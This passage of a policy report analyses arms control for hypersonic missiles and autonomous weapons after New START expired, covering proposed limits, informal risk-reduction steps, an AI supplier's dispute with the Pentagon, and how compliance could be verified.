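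A cap on gliders may not be urgent. Borrie and colleagues expected the United States and Russia to deploy no more than about a dozen intercontinental gliders each, too few to upset the balance between them. Both countries could accept a cap well above that number, which would restrict them little now and prevent a larger build-up later. China is again the difficulty, because it has only a little over 600 warheads. Equal limits at the New START level would let its force grow, while limits in proportion to today's forces would make its inferiority permanent.

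### No treaty since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now limits hypersonic missiles of any type. Inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing NATO's stated goal of defeating it in Ukraine.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump said in October that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but in January he told The New York Times, "If it expires, it expires. We'll just do a better agreement" (Kimball 2026, *Trump on New START*). Just before the treaty expired, Russia said it had received no formal reply.

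Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, describes the next few days. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding, which the Russian side confirmed and the American side did not. Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, wanted it to cover all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including its novel types, and to address China's build-up. China replied that it would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage. On 11 February Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would keep to the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

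American officials have not made the same promise. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said later that month that he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to respect the limits, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*. Neither country had visibly increased its deployments by then. Grajewski expects Russia to stay close to the old ceilings because it struggles to build new missiles while fighting in Ukraine. It could instead add warheads to its existing missiles. Putting two more warheads on each of half its deployed missiles would add over 500, and the United States would have trouble confirming the change without inspections.

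The governments have made little progress since. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in September that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November Russia and its military allies formally regretted that nobody had taken up Putin's offer (Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026). After Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told Interfax that there were still no grounds to expect formal talks soon.

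Ryabkov also said that Russia would not discuss nuclear weapons separately from new military technologies. Bloomberg Government's *End of US-Russia Nuclear Pact Inspires Limits on New Weapons* (2026) reported growing support in Washington for a new agreement that covered Russia's novel weapons. Both countries therefore want to negotiate over hypersonic missiles, but each wants to limit the other's. The larger dispute is over China. PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* reported that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said in February that true arms control was impossible without China.

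### A bar on conventional gliders on intercontinental missiles

A narrower agreement could ban conventional gliders on intercontinental missiles. This would reduce warhead ambiguity, because a country that detected an intercontinental launch would no longer have to guess whether the missile was conventional. The ban would work only if the defender believed the attacker was complying. The defender would then assume that any intercontinental missile was nuclear, so the ban would prevent false alarms only by preventing conventional launches.

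The United States would give up little by agreeing, because Congress rejected earlier plans for conventionally armed Trident and Minuteman missiles, and current US gliders have shorter ranges. Borrie and colleagues warn that the United States could revive those plans once the technology improves, so a formal promise would have some value. But the ban would not affect regional missiles such as the DF-17, which now create most of the confusion.

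Dean Wilkening, a former physicist at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, suggested a wider rule under which countries would not launch conventional hypersonic missiles from any system previously associated with nuclear weapons. Bugos and Reif thought this would apply only to Russia and China, because all American hypersonic missiles are conventional. But the US Air Force tested its ARRW glider on the B-52, a bomber that also carries nuclear cruise missiles, so the United States would have to use other aircraft or accept an exception. Vaddi and Acton similarly proposed keeping nuclear gliders off ships and submarines that carry conventional versions.

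### Export restraint

Richard Speier and colleagues at RAND proposed in 2017 that the United States, Russia and China agree not to sell complete hypersonic missiles or their main components. Other countries would control exports of a wider range of parts and materials. This would keep the missiles from spreading to neighbouring rivals with little warning time, without requiring the three powers to give up anything they had.

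The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among 35 countries, already restricts exports of missiles with ranges of at least 300 kilometres and is strictest about those that can carry 500 kilograms or more. Borrie and colleagues noted that a glider that destroys its target by impact alone might count as part of the delivery vehicle rather than its payload, so the stricter rules might not apply. Maitre and Delory judged in 2023 that export controls largely covered hypersonic missiles, but China does not belong to the regime.

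The exporters also have partners they would not want to refuse. Russia and India have planned a hypersonic successor to BrahMos, and the United States has tested hypersonic vehicles with Australia. Restraint would also come too late for some countries. Maitre and Delory expected missiles like Kinzhal, which use familiar rocket technology, to spread soon because even Iran or North Korea could design them fairly easily. Export controls would work better against long-range gliders and scramjets, which are harder to build without help, but they would not address a war between the three powers that already have hypersonic weapons.

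### Gliders in exchange for missile defences

An exchange of limits would be based on Russia's explanation that Avangard is a response to American missile defences. The United States would limit its defences, and Russia, perhaps with China, would limit gliders. Both sides would be more confident that they could retaliate, and neither would need to build more missiles to overcome better interceptors. Borrie and colleagues thought that such a broad agreement might be more realistic than a treaty on gliders alone.

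Olguin sketched a possible bargain to show how complicated it would be:

- The United States would give up its missile defences and fast conventional strike weapons, and reduce its strategic nuclear forces.
- Russia would greatly reduce its short-range nuclear weapons, cut its strategic forces and return to the 1972 limits on missile defence.
- Both countries would stop developing gliders and similar weapons.
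- They would renegotiate the INF Treaty to include China.
- They would work together on civilian hypersonic craft.

The United States made such a trade when it deployed the Pershing II and then gave it up under the INF Treaty. A government could use that example to justify building gliders as bargaining chips. This is risky because other states can respond to the gliders before anyone trades them, and armed forces become reluctant to part with weapons once they have them.

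Limiting American missile defence is the harder half of the exchange. The United States wants missile defence against North Korea as well as Russia, and in 2025 the Trump administration announced a much larger shield, known as Golden Dome. Some Russian officials have suggested that new American defences may affect Russia's willingness to keep to the old nuclear limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*. The 1972 treaty let each country keep a small, fixed number of interceptors, and a new one could allow enough to stop a few North Korean missiles. Russia would still worry that the United States could quickly add more, especially if some were in space, where they would cover the whole world.

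### Withholding money

Congress could limit American missiles without waiting for Russia or China. Bugos and Reif recommended in 2021 that it withhold money to buy or deploy Dark Eagle, the Army's ground-launched glider, while allowing research to continue. They chose Dark Eagle because they thought the Army had the weakest case for its weapon. Before receiving the money, the Pentagon would have to compare the missile with alternatives, show where it could base it and explain how it would limit the risk of escalation. Congress could also insist that an ally agree to host the missile.

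They also had practical reasons for caution. ARRW's estimated total cost had risen by nearly 40 per cent within a year, and the budget for the Navy's glider had nearly doubled between 2019 and 2020. The 2007 decision on conventional Tridents shows that Congress can stop a weapon over the risk of nuclear misunderstanding. But in that case the Navy wanted to alter a famous nuclear missile, while Dark Eagle is new and conventional. Most members of Congress also wanted the United States to catch up with China and Russia.

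Congress did not slow the Dark Eagle programme. Maitre and Delory put its funding at $426 million for 2022 and an expected $806 million for 2023. Supporters can argue that stopping the missile unilaterally would give Russia and China an advantage and weaken the American position in any later negotiation. Bugos and Reif would reply that a weapon without a clear purpose is a poor bargaining chip. Withholding funds would remove one cause of Russian alarm in Europe, but a later Congress could restore the money in a single budget.

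### Matching proposals to dangers

The proposals address different dangers, and some address only part of one.

| Proposal | Disarming strike | Short warning | Warhead ambiguity | Target ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-test ban | Slows new weapons | Little effect on deployed missiles | No | No |
| Ground-launched range ban | Partly | Yes, near borders | Partly, by removing the DF-17 | Little |
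| Cap on launchers | Yes, if it counts conventional missiles | Little | No | No |
| Bar on conventional intercontinental gliders | Little | No | Yes, at long range only | No |
| Export restraint | Little between the big powers | Yes, in other regions | Little | No |
| Exchange for missile defences | Yes | No | No | No |
| Withholding US funds | Partly | Yes, near US bases abroad | Little | Little |

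A country that kept 20 conventional gliders under a strict cap would have too few for a disarming strike, which takes hundreds of missiles. It could still hit an early-warning radar, though, and even one missile might cause a misunderstanding.

Only limits on what countries attack, or changes to the systems that might be attacked, would address target ambiguity directly. Governments could promise not to strike each other's early-warning and nuclear command systems, or could stop using their own for conventional war, and neither measure would require counting missiles.

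## Steps short of a treaty

A government can promise not to attack a rival's warning radars, or build separate satellites for its own nuclear forces, without waiting for a treaty. New START has expired, and countries at the Geneva talks will not decide before 2028 whether rules on autonomous weapons should be binding, so most of the measures the nuclear powers could adopt soon are informal. Some informal measures have worked for decades, but none has clearly slowed purchases of new weapons.

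### Klare's ladder

Klare doubts that a single treaty could cover technologies as different as drones, missiles and cyberweapons. He proposes a series of steps, beginning with those that rivals can take while they still distrust each other. The first is to make the weapons' dangers widely known, because governments will not restrain a weapon until they understand its dangers. Experts from rival countries can then meet, even when their governments are barely speaking. Each government can adopt some of the experts' ideas alone, in the hope that others will do the same. Official talks come next, because each side needs to learn how the other sees the risks before they can negotiate binding agreements, which are the last step.

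The German foreign ministry held conferences on new military technology in 2019, 2020 and 2021 to raise awareness. At the end of the 2020 meeting, the foreign ministers of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and the Czech Republic jointly warned of "mounting risks for international peace and stability". None of these countries has nuclear weapons of its own, and the governments that Klare most needs to persuade did not join the warning.

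Diplomats call a meeting of private experts "Track 2", and one that adds former officials or others with government ties "Track 1.5". In December 2019 the Pugwash Conferences, a long-running series of meetings between scientists from rival countries, brought several dozen people to Geneva to discuss hypersonic weapons, including the technology, the reasons countries want it and the risks of using it. No government has since adopted a limit on the missiles. The Arms Control Association held five online workshops on new weapons in 2021 and 2022, with former officials among the 12 to 20 participants. Bugos, who wrote up the results, reports that some participants kept doubting whether governments would respect informal standards in a war. Expert meetings cost little, and governments can take up a proposal years later, so the lack of quick results is not a strong argument against holding them.

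In one case, restraint by a single government spread quickly. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out missile tests that destroy satellites. Seven other countries made the same promise within months, and in December more than 150 voted for a UN resolution that urged all countries to do so. But the seven did not include Russia, China or India, the only other countries that have destroyed satellites in such tests. The promise also covers only tests, so it would not stop a country from shooting down an early-warning satellite in a war.

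Official talks proved more fragile. On 30 September 2021 American and Russian diplomats agreed in Geneva to set up a working group on "Capabilities and Actions With Strategic Effects", which would presumably have discussed hypersonic missiles and other new weapons. Less than five months later Russia invaded Ukraine, President Joe Biden suspended the talks, and the group never met. Such talks depend on tolerable relations, so they tend to stop when relations break down and a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

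Klare's priorities for binding agreements are bans on attacking nuclear command systems and on sending autonomous swarms against missile submarines and mobile missiles. No government has begun negotiating either ban.

Klare ranks the steps by how easily governments might accept them, but ease of acceptance is a poor guide to how much good a step would do. For example, a country that separated its own command systems might prevent more confusion than a treaty would.

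### Promises not to attack nuclear command systems

Klare suggests that the leaders of the nuclear powers issue a simple joint statement promising not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems. A later treaty could extend the promise to missile strikes. Acton concedes that nobody could verify such a promise "in the traditional sense", but thinks countries could still enforce it, because each could detect an intrusion and retaliate. The threat of retaliation would deter only attackers who expected the victim to notice.

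States would find such a promise hardest to make for systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, where it would help most. China, for instance, would have to leave alone the American early-warning satellites that also alert US bases in Asia. It might also suspect the United States of moving more conventional work onto satellites covered by the promise. A promise limited to systems that serve only nuclear forces would be easier to accept, but it would leave out the shared systems that cause the confusion.

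India and Pakistan have a narrower arrangement. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of these facilities every January since 1992. The exchange continued after the fighting of May 2025. The agreement covers places such as reactors and fuel plants but not military headquarters, so it did not protect the Nur Khan air base, which Indian missiles hit during that fighting.

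### Separating nuclear from conventional systems

Acton also recommends that countries separate their nuclear command systems from their conventional ones. A country can do this alone and benefit from it without relying on a rival to keep its word. Suppose the United States had one group of satellites that warned only of nuclear attack and another that alerted the defences of its overseas bases. In a regional war, China could then blind the second group without weakening America's warning of a nuclear strike. It would have no reason to attack the first group in a conventional war, so Washington would be less likely to misread its intentions.

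The main obstacle is cost, since armed forces share these systems to save money and effort. Bugos mentions a cheaper option, a small American system that would do only the basics needed to order nuclear retaliation. Bugos also suggests that the United States keep its old command system running beside the new one until the new one has proved itself. This would protect against software flaws and hackers but do little about confusion over targets.

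Separation also works only if rivals know which systems are nuclear and which are conventional, and a government that tells them also identifies the best targets for a deliberate first strike. A country that can put a nuclear or a conventional warhead on the same missile, as China reportedly can with its DF-26, may prefer to keep rivals unsure in the hope that they will hesitate to attack any of these missiles.

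### Hotlines, launch notices and data exchange

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis. A 1988 agreement requires each side to give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving these notices. Its half-hour warning before the Oreshnik strike in 2024 was voluntary. Extending the 1988 rule to shorter-range and air-launched missiles would make such warnings mandatory, at least for tests and exercises.

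China is not part of these American and Russian arrangements. Bugos recommends that it open a risk-reduction centre and connect it to the centres in Washington and Moscow, which exchange such messages around the clock. The connection would help only if China answered, and in February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country.

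Bugos also proposes that the American and Russian armed forces tell each other which of their hypersonic missiles are nuclear, which are conventional and which can be either, and when they plan to deploy more. This would help planners prepare in peacetime, but an officer who saw a missile that could be either on radar would still have to guess what it was carrying.

### Signalling that a missile is conventional

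To help that officer, Klare suggests that countries find a way to signal that a missile carries only a conventional warhead. He does not specify a method, which matters because an attacker with a nuclear missile would want to send the same signal.

Suppose an officer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an incoming missile is nuclear, and that every conventional missile comes with the signal. If a nuclear attacker would always fake the signal, receiving it leaves the chance at 5 per cent. If a nuclear attacker could fake it only one time in ten, receiving it lowers the chance to about 0.5 per cent. A radio message is much easier to fake than years of visible practice, such as keeping one type of missile at bases with no nuclear warheads nearby and letting foreign officers visit the bases.

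Even that might not be enough, since Congress rejected the Air Force's conventional intercontinental missiles despite its plan for separate bases.

### Circuit breakers

Since the flash crash of 2010, stock markets have added "circuit breakers", which halt trading automatically when prices move too far too fast. Scharre wants similar breakers in automated military systems, so that machines cannot take extreme measures without authenticated human approval. The US commission on AI made a similar proposal in 2021 for what it called "automated escalation tripwires". A breaker might stop a fleet's drones from firing after a set number of exchanges, or beyond a line on the map, until an officer gave a new order.

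Nobody can halt two navies at once, but a circuit breaker on one side might be enough to end an exchange. In the earlier example, each reply used 1.2 times the force of the attack it answered. If one side's machines stopped after five replies, the other side's would soon have nothing to answer, and the exchange would end after at most 11 replies. The eleventh would be about seven times as strong as the original attack.

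This model leaves out an enemy that attacks without provocation and keeps shooting after the breaker trips. An enemy that knew the limit might provoke the machines until they reached it. Navies could reduce this danger with a breaker that stopped their machines from firing at enemy ships and launchers but let them keep shooting down incoming missiles. Such a breaker would be safer to adopt alone than a limit on all firing, and it would still interrupt the kind of exchange that turns a mistaken shot into a battle.

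### Human control of nuclear launch

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US commission on AI had recommended in 2021 that the United States say this publicly and seek the same commitment from China and Russia. Neither the United States nor China is known to have changed any plan as a result of the agreement. The statement is still useful because a later government that wanted to automate the decision would have to break with it openly.

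The agreement covers only the final decision to launch. An AI system could still detect an attack, judge how serious it was and recommend a launch to a president with a few minutes to decide. Russia did not take part. It inherited a Cold War system known as Dead Hand that can order a nuclear launch automatically, and Bugos suggests that Moscow explain the conditions under which the system would do so.

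American policy shows how easily such commitments can change. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued guidance barring agencies from using AI to remove people from steps critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which cancelled the earlier memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether a classified annex or another policy still contains the ban.

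### American rules for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, does not prohibit them. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it "an inadequate response" to the weapons' ethical, legal and security risks, partly because the Pentagon has never clearly defined how much judgment is appropriate.

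Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive, but the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version by early December. CSIS argues that the update should treat the software that selects targets as a weapon, which the Geneva text does not do. The update could also loosen the rules, since Trump wanted it to fit a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

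The Pentagon does not consistently follow even its existing guidelines for AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten officials are too few to represent the whole department.

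Congress may put some of the rules into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes. The weapons would need:

- supervision by human operators and a way to stop an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that return control to a person
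- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The bill would also create a database of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to forbid AI from choosing nuclear targets. Its rule on records would go further than the Geneva text, which no longer has provisions on tracing a weapon's decisions. But in the same year the Pentagon asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of its independent testing office, which would have to check the weapons.

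### Declarations and summits

In February 2023 the United States published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, a set of non-binding guidelines that it invited other countries to endorse. More than 50 have done so, but not China or Russia. The first version called for human control over nuclear weapons use, but the United States dropped this call from the revised version it opened for endorsement that November.

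A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in the same month as the declaration. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action" that included human control over nuclear weapons use. China attended but did not endorse it, although Xi and Biden agreed to much the same principle on nuclear weapons two months later. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final text, and the United States and China were among those that declined.

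These declarations may still influence the armed forces of the countries that support them, for instance by giving their military lawyers a standard to cite. They have become less useful for preventing war between nuclear powers as those powers have dropped out.

### When a supplier refuses

Companies can also set limits. Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was using, wanted assurances in early 2026 that the armed forces would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but did not rule them out for the future. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

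Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and a parallel designation under a different law. In August a federal court in California found that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

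Trump's June memorandum makes similar refusals harder. The White House told agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. It also told them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though it allowed exceptions of up to a year. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, citing the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, link the rule directly to the Anthropic dispute.

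The government has a reasonable point, since soldiers cannot rely on a weapon that its maker might switch off during a battle. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails. Supplier restraint is weak in practice because the customer can go elsewhere. In the same memorandum, Trump told the Pentagon to make it easier to buy the most advanced models from several companies, so a refusal by one would cause a delay at most. A joint refusal by all the leading developers would be far more effective, but none could count on the others, and developers in rival countries would be under no pressure to join.

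### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first time the three countries' leaders had held a meeting of their own. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full four-point text. The leaders committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to produce more refined fuel, and agreed that international courts must not abuse their jurisdiction. They also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

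The declaration does not mention AI, autonomous weapons or hypersonic missiles. It sets no limit on any weapon and no date for the dialogue. It does not repeat the 2024 commitment to human control of nuclear launch, although Trump said that he and Xi had agreed in a separate conversation that guardrails on AI were good. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi had urged the other two leaders to keep communication channels open and set up ways to prevent and manage crises, but the final text left that out too.

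The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that Putin acknowledged the declaration did not set ambitious goals and was not binding. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, called its sentence about nuclear war "positive" but wanted action on disarmament.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The leaders of the five permanent members of the Security Council repeated the sentence on 3 January 2022, and 52 days later Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, uses this history to mock the sentence. But by the end of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up the risk-reduction centres and had signed the INF Treaty. Since the words were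 the same in 1985 and 2022, the outcome depended on what the governments did next.

The promised dialogue could be more valuable than the declaration. It would restore the kind of talks that ended in 2022, and it would include China, which has consistently rejected three-way negotiations on reducing nuclear weapons. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the three countries would stay in contact at the working level. An early test will be whether officials agree on a date and on an agenda that includes new weapons, as Russia wants.

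### Faster purchases alongside voluntary rules

Voluntary steps are quick because governments do not have to settle every definition or arrange inspections. The UN vote came eight months after the American promise on satellite tests, while governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. An American president can also adopt voluntary steps without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs, but the next president can drop them just as easily.

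Voluntary steps may also take the place of binding limits. In Geneva, the United States has offered codes and declarations as an alternative to a treaty, and a government that endorses one can claim to have dealt with the problem. Supporters can reply that the choice is often between a weak measure and nothing. That is convincing for hypersonic missiles, where no talks exist, but less so for autonomous weapons, because many governments are ready to negotiate and might settle for a declaration if one were available.

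The clearest weakness of voluntary rules is that they rarely affect how many weapons a country buys. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots across the armed forces. A four-star officer will lead it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A Pentagon memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary law. The command could therefore be operating before the Geneva group recommends in 2028 whether rules on such weapons should be binding.

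The Senate committee saw no conflict between the two aims. The bill would require human supervision, and it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons. It would also create a command for them. This combination could work against some dangers, such as a flash war, which depends more on whether commanders can stop their machines than on how many they have. But the threat to hidden nuclear forces does depend on numbers, because thousands of drones could search for a rival's submarines while obeying every rule about human supervision.

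## Whether limits could be checked and whether rivals would keep them

A rule that people must supervise autonomous weapons reassures a nuclear power only if that country can tell whether its rivals obey. Compliance is unusually hard to check because a permitted weapon and a forbidden one may differ only in their software. Missiles are easier to inspect and count, but countries have broken missile treaties too.

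### The same drone with and without a pilot

An armed drone, like the Ukrainian drones with target lock, looks the same whether its software waits for an operator's command or chooses targets by itself. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that making a remotely controlled drone autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch.

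Inspecting a weapon's code would not solve the verification problem. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject such inspections as far too intrusive, and notes that the owner could load a different version after the inspectors left. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, add that an update can spread through a whole fleet much faster than a country can build new missiles.

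### Records, seals and attack logs

Design and test records could expose a large programme. Gubrud and Altmann think powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing without an operator in control, which a country would struggle to hide. However, developers can do some of the testing in simulation. Inspectors could compare a country's declarations with its test ranges, budgets and training manuals. They would probably miss a small change to a weapon already in service, such as an update that lets a drone with target lock look for a replacement target.

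Inspectors could look at the hardware instead. CSET's *AI Verification*, a 2021 report from a Georgetown University research centre, suggests checking whether a weapon contains AI chips and what they control. Inspectors could also compute a "hash" of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it on later visits. This suits a few large weapons better than cheap drones that an army replaces by the thousand. Finding an AI chip is weak evidence that a drone is autonomous, because the drone may need one just to follow a target that its operator has marked. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, considers the absence of an AI chip strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous. The radar-hunting Harpy is an exception, since a weapon can home in on radio emissions without an AI chip.

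Gubrud and Altmann propose checking attacks afterwards, through records that a country cannot secretly change:

1. The operator's console records the video on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander.
2. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, computes a hash of this record and notes the time. The country keeps the record itself.
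3. The console sends the hash to the weapon, where another glass box stores it and notes when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attack.
5. Months later, the organisation asks for the record of a particular attack and checks that it still produces the same hash.

If the hashes differ, someone has altered the record. If the weapon fired before the console issued a command, no operator ordered the shot. Altmann suggests that the organisation investigate attacks that are suspicious or chosen at random. If it examined 5 per cent of attacks at random, it would have a 64 per cent chance of catching at least one illegal attack if there were 20, but only a 5 per cent chance if there were one.

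The logs would miss attacks by weapons that a country had never registered. An operator who approved every target the software offered would also pass the check, because the logs show that a person gave the command, not whether the person thought about it. Altmann proposes that drones that destroy themselves send their data to the control station before impact, but jamming often cuts the link at that moment, so a government could blame the enemy for a missing record. Altmann expects the equipment to cost little compared with the weapons, which is more convincing for a large drone than for one that costs a few hundred dollars.

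### Wreckage and visible limits

Investigators can also examine drones that crash or fail to explode. Kallenborn lists flight logs, images and components as possible evidence. A drone with no means of receiving commands almost certainly attacked on its own. Very fast reactions, or a swarm too large for any plausible number of operators, would also be suspicious. But drones can follow routes programmed in advance, and military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

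A case from Libya shows how hard it is to check limits on autonomous weapons. A United Nations report in March 2021 alleged that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 that way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest regulating features that outsiders can see, such as size, weight, endurance or payload. A treaty could ban all small armed drones, for instance, whether or not a person controls them. This would avoid the problem of checking software, but it would also forbid weapons that nobody objected to. Altmann would have preferred a ban on all armed drones, but considers it too late because about 40 countries already have them.

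Limits on endurance are more promising for nuclear stability. An uncrewed submarine with a range of a few hundred kilometres could not follow a missile submarine across an ocean, whatever its software. Inspectors could check the size of its batteries or fuel tanks. However, an endurance limit would also restrict scientific craft, and it would not stop short-range drones from waiting outside a rival's port.

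A limit on target types is harder to check. A sensor that homes in on radar emissions cannot find a soldier, but a camera can find a soldier or a tank, and the software determines which one the drone attacks. Scharre and Lamberth also propose rules about behaviour that rivals can observe, such as how uncrewed ships act near other vessels. Rivals could notice dangerous behaviour in peacetime, but a software update could change that behaviour at the start of a war.

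Checking limits on hypersonic missiles is easier in most respects, as the table shows.

| | Hypersonic missiles | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What separates permitted from forbidden | Range, number or type of missile | Often only the software |
| Signs visible from outside | Flight tests, large factories and launchers | Few, unless the treaty limits physical features |
| What inspectors can count | Missiles and launchers | Drones, but not which of them are autonomous |
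| Time needed to break the rules after an inspection | Months or years | Possibly minutes |
| What remains uncertain | The type of warhead | Who chose the target |

Inspectors can sometimes check even the warhead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts how inspectors under the 1987 INF Treaty had to distinguish the forbidden SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They measured the neutrons from the warheads, which were arranged differently in the two missiles. No comparable instrument can detect whether a drone is autonomous.

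### When cheating pays

A treaty can work without perfect checks. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator quoted in *AI Verification*, thought it was enough to detect a militarily significant violation in time to "deny the other side the benefit". Governments still have to decide how much uncertainty they will accept. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a ban on all nuclear tests would need. According to War on the Rocks, each side's number was a political judgement rather than a scientific finding. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

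A simple example shows how detection affects the incentive to cheat. Suppose two rival countries can each build a weapon or refrain. If both refrain, each gets a benefit of 3. If both build, each gets 2. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. The numbers are invented, and only their order and spacing matter.

If neither country can check whether the other is keeping to a limit, each does better by building, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if its rival refrains, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival builds. Both therefore build and get 2, although each would get 3 if both refrained.

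Now suppose the two rivals agree to refrain, and a cheater is caught with probability *p*. If the cheater is caught, the other side builds too and the cheater gets 2. Otherwise the cheater gets 4. The expected benefit of cheating is 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 2*p*, which is more than the 3 from honest restraint only when *p* is below one half.

The threshold changes if the assumptions do.

| Change to the example | Chance of detection needed to make cheating unprofitable |
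|---|---|
| None | More than 50% |
| Building alone is worth 10 instead of 4 | More than 87.5% |
| The rival wrongly accuses an honest country one time in five, and both then build | More than 60% |
| A rival that detects cheating needs half the period to catch up | Even certain detection only makes cheating break even |

The second row resembles a war, in which a temporary advantage may decide the outcome. The last row shows why Nitze insisted that violations be detected "in time". Missile limits meet this standard fairly well, because a country needs years to build enough missiles for a disarming strike, and its rival can use those years to respond. Violations involving autonomous weapons are less likely to be detected, but a rival may be able to respond faster. If it already has similar drones and tested software, it could switch the drones to autonomous operation almost at once. Both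 countries would then have reason to keep such software ready, so the agreement would amount to a promise not to use it.

The example also leaves out other countries. The United States and Russia might both prefer restraint to building, but not if China builds. The example assumes that both countries value the outcomes equally, although one that expects to win a race will find restraint less attractive. It also assumes that a government will respond to any violation it finds, but the government may lack the money or prefer to avoid a confrontation.

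### Whether an arms race is under way

Klare describes a "race to weaponize" new technologies. In an arms race, each country builds more weapons because its rivals do. Rising budgets alone do not prove that this is happening, because a country may be buying weapons for other reasons.

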